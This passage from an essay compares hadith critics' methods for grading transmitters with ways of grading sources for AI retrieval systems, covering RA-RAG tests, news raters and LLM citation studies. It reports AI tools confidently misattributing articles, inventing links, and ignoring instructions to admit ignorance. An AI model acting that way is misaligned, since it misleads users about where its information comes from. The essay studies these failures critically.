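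Unlike the hadith critics, RA-RAG has to deal with a language model that can answer from its own knowledge, in which case the source would receive credit for what the model knew. Given irrelevant documents, a small model (Llama 3 8B) did not follow the instruction to say "I don't know" and answered about 26% of trivia questions correctly. RA-RAG therefore uses a separate program to discard answers that the documents don't support, which reduced the 26% to 4%. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that covered few questions, the system's accuracy was 53.7% with this filter and 49.0% without it.

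### The test with nine simulated sources

For their hardest test, Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources. A good source was correct 90% of the time and an adversary 10%. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with Llama 3 8B as the language model.

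| Adversaries among the nine sources | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 55.3 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 29.4 |
| Simple majority of sources | 74.0 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 62.9 | 55.8 |

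With one adversary, grading sources was no better than a simple majority vote. With seven, RA-RAG was right 55.8% of the time and the majority vote 32.7%. RA-RAG also did about as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, so its estimates must have been good. Even with perfect grades, accuracy fell as adversaries were added, partly because with seven adversaries, about 16% of the questions had no documents in either of the two remaining good sources.

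The method relies on agreement, but it works even when seven sources out of nine are liars because the liars rarely agree with each other. For each question, the researchers had a language model write nine different wrong answers, and each source that was due to be wrong picked one at random, independently of the others. Two liars who were both wrong about a question therefore gave the same answer only one time in nine.

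With seven adversaries, the true answer gets an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 votes from the good sources and 7 × 0.6 × 0.1 from the adversaries, or 1.5 in total. The nine wrong answers share the other 3.9 votes, about 0.43 each. The true answer therefore usually wins the first round of voting, even though most of the votes go to false answers.

If the seven adversaries had agreed on one lie per question, the lie would have received about 3.8 votes against 1.5 for the truth. The first round would usually have chosen the lie and given the adversaries high grades, and later rounds would have increased their weight. Hwang and colleagues did not test this case, though it is the more worrying one on the real web, where false sources often share a motive or copy one another. Their results show that RA-RAG copes with many careless sources, but are little evidence of how it would do against an organized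 campaign.

### The test with real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two American politicians and a breaking-news account on X. For the politicians, they used claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already judged. They themselves checked the X account's posts from the first two weeks of January 2025. The system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, retrieved 20 results from Google News, and took a vote among the sources of those results.

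| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates put the three in the right order and are off by at most eight percentage points. The individual verdicts on the X account are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every post true would have been right 73.8% of the time (180 of 244 posts). Hwang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of other coverage of very recent news.

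The politicians were probably an easy case. News coverage of a claim that PolitiFact has judged often mentions the fact-check, so the search may have found PolitiFact's verdict or an article based on it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits news with plenty of fact-checking and would be hard to apply to specialized subjects, which have few sources to compare. PolitiFact chooses statements that seem to need checking, so Politician A's "actual reliability" of 0.165 is a rate for disputed claims and doesn't measure the accuracy of his or her other statements.

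RA-RAG calculates its grades in advance, and they stay fixed until someone reruns the estimate. Hwang and colleagues note that a reliable source could spread a lot of false information before the next update, for example if its account is hacked.

### When the majority is wrong

All these methods grade a source against an answer derived from the sources' own answers. Suppose sources A, B and C each answer five questions, and the true answer is always *x*.

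| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Agreement with majority | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | x | x | x | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | x | x | x | y | x | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | y | x | y | y | x | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Majority | x | x | x | y | x | | |

A is the only source that is always right, but it ranks second. B and C made the same mistake on question 4, so A loses a mark there and B gains one.

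More rounds of voting do not help. RA-RAG's rescaling with N = 3 gives A a weight of 1.4, B 2.0 and C 0.8. On question 4, the true answer now has a total weight of 1.4 and the false one 2.8. The same answers win as before, so the grades don't change and the program stops with the wrong ranking.

Agreement can nevertheless reveal more than this example suggests, if errors are independent. Take yes-or-no questions and three sources that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The first and third agree with probability 0.66, and the last two with probability 0.62. Now double each figure and subtract 1, which gives c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. The accuracy p₁ of the first source then follows from the agreement rates alone:

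(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.64

so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and p₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. Nothing in the data can decide between these. Three sources that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as the three good ones. To choose the higher figure, one has to assume that the sources are generally better than a coin toss. With enough independent sources that is a reasonable assumption about teachers' students or encyclopedias, and a poor one about websites that sell a miracle cure.

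In their 2018 paper *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?*, Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow simulated agents that reasoned perfectly but did not know how good their evidence was. Some graded a source after learning whether its reports were true, while others graded it by how well its reports fitted what they already believed. Misjudging the evidence made the agents' beliefs less accurate, and under some conditions no strategy prevented this.

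Grading sources by fit can make an agent trust a source less for being right. For example, an agent might be 80% sure that a claim is true. It meets a source that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time), and the source denies the claim. A good source would deny it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a useless one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is good falls from 50% to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. This update is correct given what the agent knows. But if the claim is false, the agent has marked down a source that was right, and it will give less weight to that source's later corrections. RA-RAG does something similar, but uses the result of the vote instead of the agent's belief.

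### Lone reports

The hadith critics made an exception for outstanding transmitters. If others had extensively corroborated a transmitter's hadiths, critics would accept a few that only he narrated. Such a report was called *sahih gharib*, "authentic rare". Brown gives the example of a report that the Prophet wore a mail helmet when he entered Mecca at its conquest. Only Malik narrated this from al-Zuhri, who had it from the Prophet's companion Anas. Malik and al-Zuhri had larger collections than almost anyone else of their time, so they were among the people most likely to know a rare hadith. Critics made no such exception for a transmitter with a record of carelessness, and al-Tirmidhi (d. 892) ruled that a hadith known only through such a person could not serve as proof.

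This exception would not help source A on question 4. Nobody else mentioned the helmet, but nobody denied it, whereas B and C contradict A. A and B both have perfect records on the other four questions. The critics' exception protects a good source that reports more than the others do, and is less useful when the others contradict that source.

RA-RAG's grading formula has a flaw: it rewards a source for claims that no other source makes. If only one source answers a checking question, its answer wins the vote, and the source gets credit for agreeing with the winner. Suppose a site covers 20 stories that other sources also cover and agrees with them on 6, for a grade of 0.3. If it then invents 80 stories that nobody else has, and the checking questions include them, its grade rises to 0.86. Shu'ba would have discarded the hadiths of a narrator who did this. The flaw could hardly show up in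 the simulation, where the chance that eight other sources all lacked an answer was below 0.1%, but exclusive stories are common on the web. A simple correction would leave out a source's own vote when grading it, and count a lone answer neither for nor against the source until it has a strong record elsewhere.

### Audits against known answers

The more general remedy for circularity is to check sources on questions whose answers are known independently. If someone looked up question 4 and found that the answer was *x*, the grades would become 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.4 for C, which are the true figures.

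The critics had two such checks. In *talqin*, as Zaman describes it, the critic presented a transmitter with unfamiliar or altered hadiths and watched whether he noticed. The critic had made the alteration himself, so he knew the right answer without needing anyone else's agreement. Shu'ba did this habitually. Ibn Hajar later allowed critics to scramble a hadith for this purpose, but only for as long as the test required, presumably because a scrambled hadith might otherwise have entered circulation.

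The critics could also inspect a narrator's notebooks. Abu Zur'a al-Razi (d. 878) consulted those of Suwayd ibn Sa'id and found them sound, but he considered Suwayd unreliable when he narrated from memory. A language model likewise needs separate grades for what it quotes from a document it is given and what it recalls from training. A developer can test its quoting by giving it a document with an altered detail and checking whether the answer repeats that detail.

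Audits cost money because people have to establish the answers, and they need a fair number of questions. If a source gets 90 out of 100 right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%, too wide a range to separate a good source from a very good one. A designer can save effort by auditing a few large sources thoroughly and grading the others by how well they agree with those, much as Muslim compared doubtful transmitters with people whose memory he already trusted.

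The choice of questions matters more than the number. Answers that everyone can verify tend to concern settled matters, such as dates and capital cities, and a site that sells supplements may get all of these right. To judge whether its claims about ibuprofen and warfarin are reliable, an auditor would have to test it on questions about drugs, and preferably about the products it sells.

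## Judging honesty, interests and the raters themselves

A transmitter with an excellent memory could still make things up, so critics also asked about his uprightness (*'adala*), meaning his honesty and character. Later textbooks define uprightness by a formal rule, widely accepted among Sunnis after the 1200s, that a transmitter had to be a Muslim, an adult, of sound mind, and free of sinful behavior and defects in honor. According to Brown's account for the Yaqeen Institute, the early critics were much more flexible and mainly wanted to know whether a man would knowingly misreport what he had heard.

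### Accurate heretics and a dishonest expert

Many transmitters held beliefs that Sunni critics considered heretical. Some were Shiites, some belonged to the Kharijite sect, and some believed in free will. By the mid-900s, Ibn Hibban could declare a consensus that critics might accept such a man's hadiths if he was not an extremist and did not try to convert others. The second condition is about interests, since a man who recruits for a cause has a reason to distort reports in its favor.

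The two most respected collectors did not keep to this rule. Al-Bukhari included two hadiths from Imran ibn Hittan, an extreme Kharijite. Muslim included a hadith from Adi ibn Thabit, a known Shiite, which states that only a believer loves Ali and only a hypocrite hates him. Shiites regard Ali as the Prophet's rightful successor, so the hadith helped Adi's own side. Ibn Ma'in described another Shiite as a man who "would rather fall from the sky than misrepresent half a word", and called him trustworthy.

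Critics could overlook bad conduct too. Ismail ibn Ulayya once got so drunk that he had to ride home on a donkey, but critics still accepted his hadiths because he was a reliable transmitter. Some of this tolerance was practical. Ibn Sa'd noted that scholars wrote down the hadiths of one staunch Shiite "out of necessity", and without such men few hadiths would have survived.

Al-Shadhakuni (d. 848 or 849) had the best memory for hadiths of his time and one of the largest collections, but critics excluded him because he was known to lie about hadiths and alter them to suit the occasion. He once awed a gathering by claiming to know a hadith from the city of Rayy that Abu Zur'a, the city's great critic, did not know. People assumed that he had invented it on the spot.

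Critics did not inquire into the honesty of the Prophet's Companions. By about 900, Sunnis held that all Companions were upright, a belief they based on verses of the Qur'an and sayings of the Prophet. They counted as a Companion any believer who had seen him, even for a moment, and died a Muslim. A designer who puts every government website on a trusted list makes a similar exception (language models already lean toward official sources) and needs a different justification for it.

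### Errors and deception

Suppose a health blog and a supplement shop have each published 1,000 claims, of which 950 are correct, so both are 95% accurate. The blog's 50 errors are spread over all its subjects. The shop's 50 errors are all among the 60 claims it has made about its own products. On those products, the blog is still right about 95% of the time, while the shop is right 17% of the time.

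Separate grades for separate subjects would expose the shop, but only if the designer divided the subjects in the right place. A grade for "medicine" might cover hundreds of harmless, correct statements about vitamins. Unlike a careless writer, whose mistakes fall more or less anywhere, a dishonest writer chooses where to lie and can raise the average by publishing many easy, true statements.

The difference also affects how much a report is worth as corroboration. A report should change our belief in a claim according to the ratio

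P(source reports the claim | it is true) / P(source reports the claim | it is false)

A weak but honest source that is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions is 1.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one (0.6 / 0.4), so its support is weak evidence. A shop that would call its product safe whether or not it was has a ratio of 1 / 1, so its support is no evidence at all. This difference may be why Ibn Abi Hatim's scale allowed a weak transmitter's report as corroboration but ruled out any use of a liar's.

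A retrieval system can't observe intentions, but it can look at the direction of the errors. If the shop's mistakes about its products were careless, about half of them should make the products look worse. In that case, the chance that 18 or more out of 20 would favor the shop is about 1 in 5,000. Such a result shows bias but doesn't prove a lie, because the owner may sincerely believe in the pills. A page that shows search engines one text and human visitors another would be stronger evidence of lying, since somebody has to set that up on purpose. Al-Shadhakuni did something fairly similar.

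### Sources that grade themselves

Sources often supply information about their own quality. A web page may carry a label saying a doctor has reviewed it, and an AI program that offers its services to other programs may publish its own accuracy figure. Choosing sources by such information can be worse than choosing at random, even when there is nothing better to go on.

Suppose a system has ten sources, of which six are right 90% of the time and four are right 40% of the time. If it picks one at random, it will be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. Now suppose every source reports its own accuracy, and all do so truthfully except one of the bad ones, which claims 95%. If the system picks the source with the highest reported accuracy, it will choose the liar every time and be right 40% of the time.

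More generally, let each source report r = q + b, where q is its true quality and b its exaggeration. A bad source outranks a good one whenever

b(bad) − b(good) > q(good) − q(bad)

Nothing in the system limits how much a source can gain by exaggerating. Being chosen brings visitors or fees, and a bad source has more need to exaggerate than a good one. If exaggerating is worthwhile, some good sources will probably start doing it too, making the scores even less informative.

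A self-reported score is still useful because someone can check it. Twenty audit questions would probably catch a source that claims a score of 95% but actually scores 40%. A source's admissions also deserve more belief than its boasts. If a site states that it publishes satire or that a manufacturer paid for an article, the system can generally believe it.

### When critics disagreed

If a source's own word is not enough, others have to rate it, and raters disagree. Critics had published verdicts on transmitters since the eighth century, so later scholars often found the same transmitter both praised and condemned. Brown describes several rules they used to decide between critics.

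When critics disagreed about a narrator, the main rule was that criticism outranked approval if the critic gave his reason. Someone who approved of the narrator might not have come across the problem, whereas a critic who described it gave others something to check. An exception was that scholars with a personal vendetta did not count as fair critics of each other.

Later scholars also adjusted for each critic's habits. Al-Juzajani (d. 873) detested Shiism, so when he dismissed a man as a heretical Shiite, they suspected exaggeration. If he approved of someone, they could be sure the man had no Shiite leanings. Abu Hatim was so strict that he rated even al-Shafi'i, the founder of a major school of law, only "truthful," the second level on his son's scale. Ibn Ma'in was also harsh, so his approval carried great weight.

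A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a strict critic approves of 50% of good transmitters and 5% of bad ones, while a lenient critic approves of 95% of good ones and 60% of bad ones. Before hearing from either critic, we think a transmitter is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Verdict | Strict critic: chance the man is good | Lenient critic: chance the man is good |
|---|---|---|
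| Approves | 91% | 61% |
| Disapproves | 34% | 11% |

A critic's verdict on a narrator is stronger evidence when it goes against the critic's usual tendency, as when a strict critic approves or a lenient one disapproves. A system that averages ratings from several organizations loses this information unless it first works out how often each one gives good ratings.

Ibn Ishaq (d. 767), who wrote the most famous biography of the Prophet, is a good test case for the rules. Malik, Ibn al-Qattan and Ibn Hanbal considered him highly unreliable because he accepted hadiths from questionable narrators and from Christians and Jews. But Shu'ba thought him impeccable, and Ibn al-Madini called him one of the pivots of hadith transmission in his age.

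A scholar would first set aside Malik's verdict, because he and Ibn Ishaq had a well-documented feud. The other critics' reason is on record, so their criticism should outrank Shu'ba's praise. But they objected to the people from whom Ibn Ishaq took his material, not to his honesty or memory. A scholar could therefore check whom Ibn Ishaq named in each isnad, and worry most about reports where that person was weak. In practice, all six main Sunni collections used him, though al-Bukhari and Muslim did so only for occasional supporting narrations.

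The same approach would suit a news site that quotes accurately but will quote anyone.

### NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to rate news sites and sells the ratings to advertisers and other customers. It uses nine criteria worth a total of 100 points, and a site gets either all or none of the points for each criterion.

| NewsGuard criterion | Points |
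|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
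| Names the people who create its content | 5 |

NewsGuard's criterion on corrections is close to Shu'ba's test of whether a man took back an acknowledged error. Adding up points is less like the critics' method. A site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met the other eight criteria would score 78, well above the 60 that NewsGuard has used as its main dividing line. It would probably also lose the 18 points for responsible reporting, leaving it at exactly 60. Al-Shadhakuni's good memory could not make up for his lies, so a designer who wants to follow the critics should exclude sources for deliberate falsehood, whatever their total score.

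Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller American organization, places each outlet on a scale from left to right. It separately grades factual reporting from "very high" to "very low", based on factors such as failed fact-checks, sourcing and transparency. Its overall credibility rating takes both into account, so a strongly partisan outlet can rank below a centrist one with the same factual record. Ibn Ma'in would not have marked down the honest Shiite narrator in this way. A system that uses these ratings to judge accuracy should use the factual grade, not the overall one.

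In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and found that the ratings largely agreed. They then combined the six sets into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 websites. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) explains that Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation in the data.

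Agreement among the six raters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not all independent. One of them, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, draws its list from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The raters also share professional ideas about good journalism, and if one of these ideas is wrong, their scores will all reflect the error.

Researchers have used the combined scores widely, but with different cut-offs. A site that scores 0.55 is "high-quality" in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), where the cut-off is 0.5, but "questionable" in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), where only scores above 0.66 count as "reliable".

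The list is also incomplete and aging. It had scores for 71.5% of the news domains that AI search systems cited in *News Source Citing Patterns*, though these domains received 80.8% of the citations. To exclude dead sites, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) kept only those among the 5.5 million most popular websites as of September 2022, which removed more than a third of the list. The 2026 study still used the scores as its standard of truth.

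### The charge of political bias

The most common accusation against the raters is that they favor the left. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compared the combined scores with a measure of whether Democrats or Republicans shared each site, and found that scores tended to be lower for sites with more right-leaning audiences (r = −0.35). The correlation is weak, and it would also appear if the raters were fair and right-leaning sites published more falsehoods, so it can't settle whether the raters are biased. A better test would be to have people check a sample of claims from both kinds of outlet without knowing where each claim came from.

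In the United States this argument has reached the courts. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* recounts most of the history. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. He also wrote that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018. Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the demand was for an antitrust inquiry into whether companies had colluded to withhold advertising from news outlets.

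NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low ratings. Its co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards*, attributes the FTC's action to lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative channel that NewsGuard rates well below its competitor Fox News. The two ratings show that NewsGuard does not give all conservative outlets the same grade, but they do not rule out a smaller penalty that applies to all of them.

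The critics' rules would help somewhat here. Newsmax has a grievance against NewsGuard, so its complaint should count for little without evidence. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in defending its product. The accusation would be much stronger if Newsmax identified particular ratings and showed which criterion NewsGuard had misapplied, because anyone could then check it.

The legal dispute remains open:

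- In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.
- In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. By then it had handed over more than 41,000 pages.
- In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups and withdrew its demand for records. The settlements stop the groups from steering advertising by "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it.
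- A federal judge then refused to block the FTC's measures for the time being, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.

MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that the appeal court heard the case on October 6. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered. The court seems not to have ruled by early December. The settlements cover advertising and do not stop AI companies from using the ratings. But an AI company that depends on one rater should consider what would happen if that rater lost much of its income.

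### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of sites in an afternoon. Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the domain names of 7,523 news sites, and asked each model to rate every site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it did not know the site.

The models agreed with one another much more than with human experts. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. The average correlation between a model and the combined expert scores was 0.50. The models had presumably learned similar things, including the same mistakes, from similar text.

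This limits what a designer can gain by asking several models. If each of nine models ranks the sites and we average their ranks, these figures imply a correlation with the experts of about

0.50 / √(1/9 + 8/9 × 0.79) = 0.55

If the models had differed from the experts independently of one another, two models would have correlated at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of all nine would have correlated with the experts at 0.87. Their differences were not independent, so agreement among nine models is little stronger evidence than one model's rating. Later hadith scholars, by contrast, gave great weight to the agreement of Ibn Mahdi and Yahya al-Qattan, and it mattered that both men had examined the transmitters' material themselves.

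Some of the errors were misidentifications. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org). Within each company's family of models, smaller ones made more of these errors and larger ones declined to answer more often. Prama and Islam found the same pattern with Bangladesh's 20 most popular news outlets in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*. These models date from 2024, and a current one could look the site up first. Declining to rate an unfamiliar site is still the better behavior, since hadith critics also kept "unknown" separate from "weak".

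Yang and Menczer also found political bias. They took 2,683 sites with known partisan audiences and told the models to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The models favored sites on the assigned side. With no role assigned, all the models leaned liberal. A system that tailors its tone to a user's politics could therefore change its source grades without anyone intending it.

*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* describes a more careful method, which is to ask the model a series of questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combine the answers. This at least gives a designer reasons that can be inspected, and hadith critics required such reasons for a negative verdict.

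Even a good rating may not predict what the model does with a document. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices when the same types of source contradicted each other. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was for the same source type as their behavior favored, but stronger. In 38, it was for the opposite type. In the behavioral tests, all 13 models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, although popularity is weak evidence of accuracy. A developer has to test a system on conflicting documents to learn how it weights its sources.

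### Which outlets models cite

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran such a test for politics. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024, each with one article from the left and one from the right about the same event. Five models had to answer a question from the two articles and cite what they used. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and calculated

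CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The CPI was positive for all five models, ranging from 5.0% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 10.6% for the larger one, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. A CPI of 10.6% means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. This preference is modest in any one answer but would add up over millions of answers.

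Dai and colleagues then removed the outlets' names or swapped them between the two articles, and concluded that the models were responding to the names. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but did poorly from the text alone. Telling the models to avoid political bias made the preference stronger.

An outlet's name also carries its reputation for accuracy. Expert scores are somewhat lower for sites with right-leaning audiences, so a model that chose outlets by these scores, regardless of politics, would probably cite left-leaning outlets more often too. The test paired articles by event and relevance, but not by the reliability of their outlets. Repeating it with outlets that have equal factual grades would help separate the effect of politics from that of reliability.

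*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to use when checking claims. ChatGPT and Claude cited mostly *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN, and seldom Fox News or the *New York Post*. Gemini showed less preference among the ten, but 99.4% of its citations were to sources outside the list, so the test provides almost no evidence about its preferences.

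AI systems may favor some sources because they can access them, rather than because they judge them reliable. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, argues in a report on propaganda in AI citations (FDD, 2026) that models often send readers to state-run media because these are free, while many major Western outlets charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers. If so, better grades would not solve the problem, because the system cannot read the higher-graded source. Recording when a source was unavailable would help a developer tell whether the system passed over a newspaper or could not open it.

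## Checking that each link had contact with the one before

An isnad could name only accurate, honest people and still have a gap. If a narrator quoted a teacher he had never met, he must have got the report from somebody the chain did not name. Critics therefore required direct contact at every link, which they called *ittisal* ("contiguity"). They called a chain with a gap *munqati'* ("broken") and treated it as unreliable.

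A hidden link can make a chain much less reliable. Suppose a chain names four transmitters who each pass on 95% of reports accurately. If their errors are independent, a report has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of being passed on accurately by all four. An unnamed fifth transmitter who gets only 60% right would lower this to 49% without changing the isnad.

### Ages, places and wording

According to Jonathan Brown's account for the Yaqeen Institute, critics tried to identify everyone from whom a transmitter had heard hadiths. They compared each teacher's death date with the student's age and checked whether the two could have been in the same place at the same time. If a teacher died in Basra in 720, a man born in 718 could not have studied with him, and a man born in 700 who never left Egypt probably had not.

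Critics also looked at how each narrator described receiving the report. A narrator who said "he narrated to me" (*haddathani*) or "I heard from him" was claiming direct contact, and critics accepted the claim unless he was a known liar. "According to" (*'an*) was ambiguous, because narrators used it both for what a teacher had told them and for what they had heard secondhand.

Critics disagreed about how much evidence of contact the ambiguous phrase needed. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj accepted it if the two men had lived at the same time and had probably met. Ibn Abd al-Barr (d. 1070) and al-Khatib al-Baghdadi wanted proof that they had met at least once. Both sides said that the great critics agreed with them, so at least one side was wrong about that. The dispute matters when two men lived in the same city for ten years but left no record of a meeting. Muslim's rule accepts what one reported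 from the other, but it also lets in some reports that came through an unnamed intermediary.

Even proof that a student had met a teacher did not show that the student had heard a particular hadith from him. Shu'ba went through the hadiths of his teacher Qatada and found that Qatada had heard only three from Abu al-Aliya, one of the men Qatada cited.

From the mid-700s, transmitters took care to state how they had received a report. The best methods were to hear the teacher read his hadiths aloud or to read them back to him, and scholars argued about which was more accurate. They trusted a student much less if he had only received the teacher's book to copy or had only a general permission to transmit. They had no confidence in a man who had merely found a book, without any transmission from its author.

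The scholar al-Awza'i once gave a student a book of his hadiths, and the student asked whether he could say "he narrated to me". Al-Awza'i told him to use that phrase only for hadiths that al-Awza'i had narrated to him directly. For the rest, he should say "al-Awza'i said" or "according to al-Awza'i".

A retrieval system would rank the methods differently, since software can copy a text exactly and has no teacher to listen to. But it could record its method just as precisely, noting whether the model received the whole page, received only the short excerpt shown in a search result, or received nothing and answered from its training.

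### Tadlis and mursal reports

*Tadlis* is wording a citation so that it hides the intermediary who passed on the report. Some transmitters did this because the intermediary was unreliable or held beliefs that Sunnis rejected. Others had harmless reasons. A student might leave a dictation session to relieve himself, get the hadiths he had missed from a classmate, and later say "Teacher so-and-so said". Tadlis was so common that, according to Brown, only Shu'ba was known never to have done it.

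Critics questioned transmitters to find out whom they left out. Sufyan ibn Uyayna omitted only reliable people, so critics trusted him even when he named no intermediary. Ibn Ishaq often omitted weak transmitters, so critics relied on him only where he said that he had heard the report directly. The exception for Sufyan is sensible because a missing name does little harm if everyone it could refer to is reliable. But it depended on somebody having checked whom he omitted, so an AI company can't claim the same exception just because its product usually finds good pages.

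A *mursal* report has a more obvious gap, because the person quoting the Prophet never met him. Malik, for example, died more than 160 years after the Prophet. Early scholars often quoted the Prophet this way when they discussed a legal question informally and saw no need to recite an isnad. Later critics almost always considered such reports, even al-Zuhri's, unreliable, though they highly valued his opinions on other transmitters.

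They made exceptions where they could work out the missing source. Al-Shafi'i accepted the mursal reports of Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab (d. 713) because the man he left out was his father-in-law, Abu Hurayra, the Companion who knew the most hadiths.

The reports of al-Hasan al-Basri were more controversial. Ibn Sirin called them useless because al-Hasan took hadiths from anyone. Yahya al-Qattan said he had studied all of them and found versions with full isnads for all but two. Al-Qattan had checked the reports themselves, while Ibn Sirin had judged only how al-Hasan collected them. But finding those versions doesn't prove that al-Hasan's own sources were good, since he may have heard the same reports from less reliable narrators.

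### From the page to the event

A web page can report an event first hand, cite the place where its author read about it, or repeat another page without saying so. Suppose a mayor announces that the town's swimming pool will close. A local paper, the *Gazette*, writes that the mayor "told our reporter", which claims direct contact. A second site writes "according to the *Gazette*" and links to the article. A third writes "The mayor said on Tuesday that the pool will close." Its author may have been at the announcement or may have read the *Gazette*. "The mayor said" is as ambiguous as *'an*, and if the author got the story from the *Gazette*, the wording amounts to tadlis.

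A language model can quickly sort pages by such phrases, but a dishonest site can invent an interview. Dates and places help catch this, as they did for the hadith critics. A site with no staff in the region probably did not attend the announcement. An analysis published ten minutes after a 300-page report can't be based on a full reading of it.

Journalists have no convention as strict as "he narrated to me", so an ambiguous phrase is only weak evidence that the writer is hiding something. A system could apply Muslim's standard to the claim about the swimming pool and accept that a local outlet probably heard the mayor. For a claim that two drugs are safe together, it would be wiser to require evidence of contact, such as a link to the trial or a quotation that matches it.

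The most familiar mursal report on the web is the claim that "studies show" something, with no study cited. A system could treat these claims as al-Qattan treated al-Hasan's mursal reports, by taking 50 from one outlet and looking for the studies. If it finds good studies for 48 of them, it has some reason to accept the outlet's other unsourced statements. If it finds them for only 12, it should require a source every time.

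### Whether the cited page exists

The link from the page to the AI system's answer raises three separate questions: whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model used it.

The Tow Center's 2025 test of eight AI search tools found many links to pages that did not exist. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the center's account in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and gave every excerpt to each tool, for 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited a link that led to an error page. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

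The figures are a poor guide to everyday use today, because the researchers ran each query once, people seldom use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the tools are now old. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links that ten later models and research agents had given in answers to research questions. They tried to open each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was none, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

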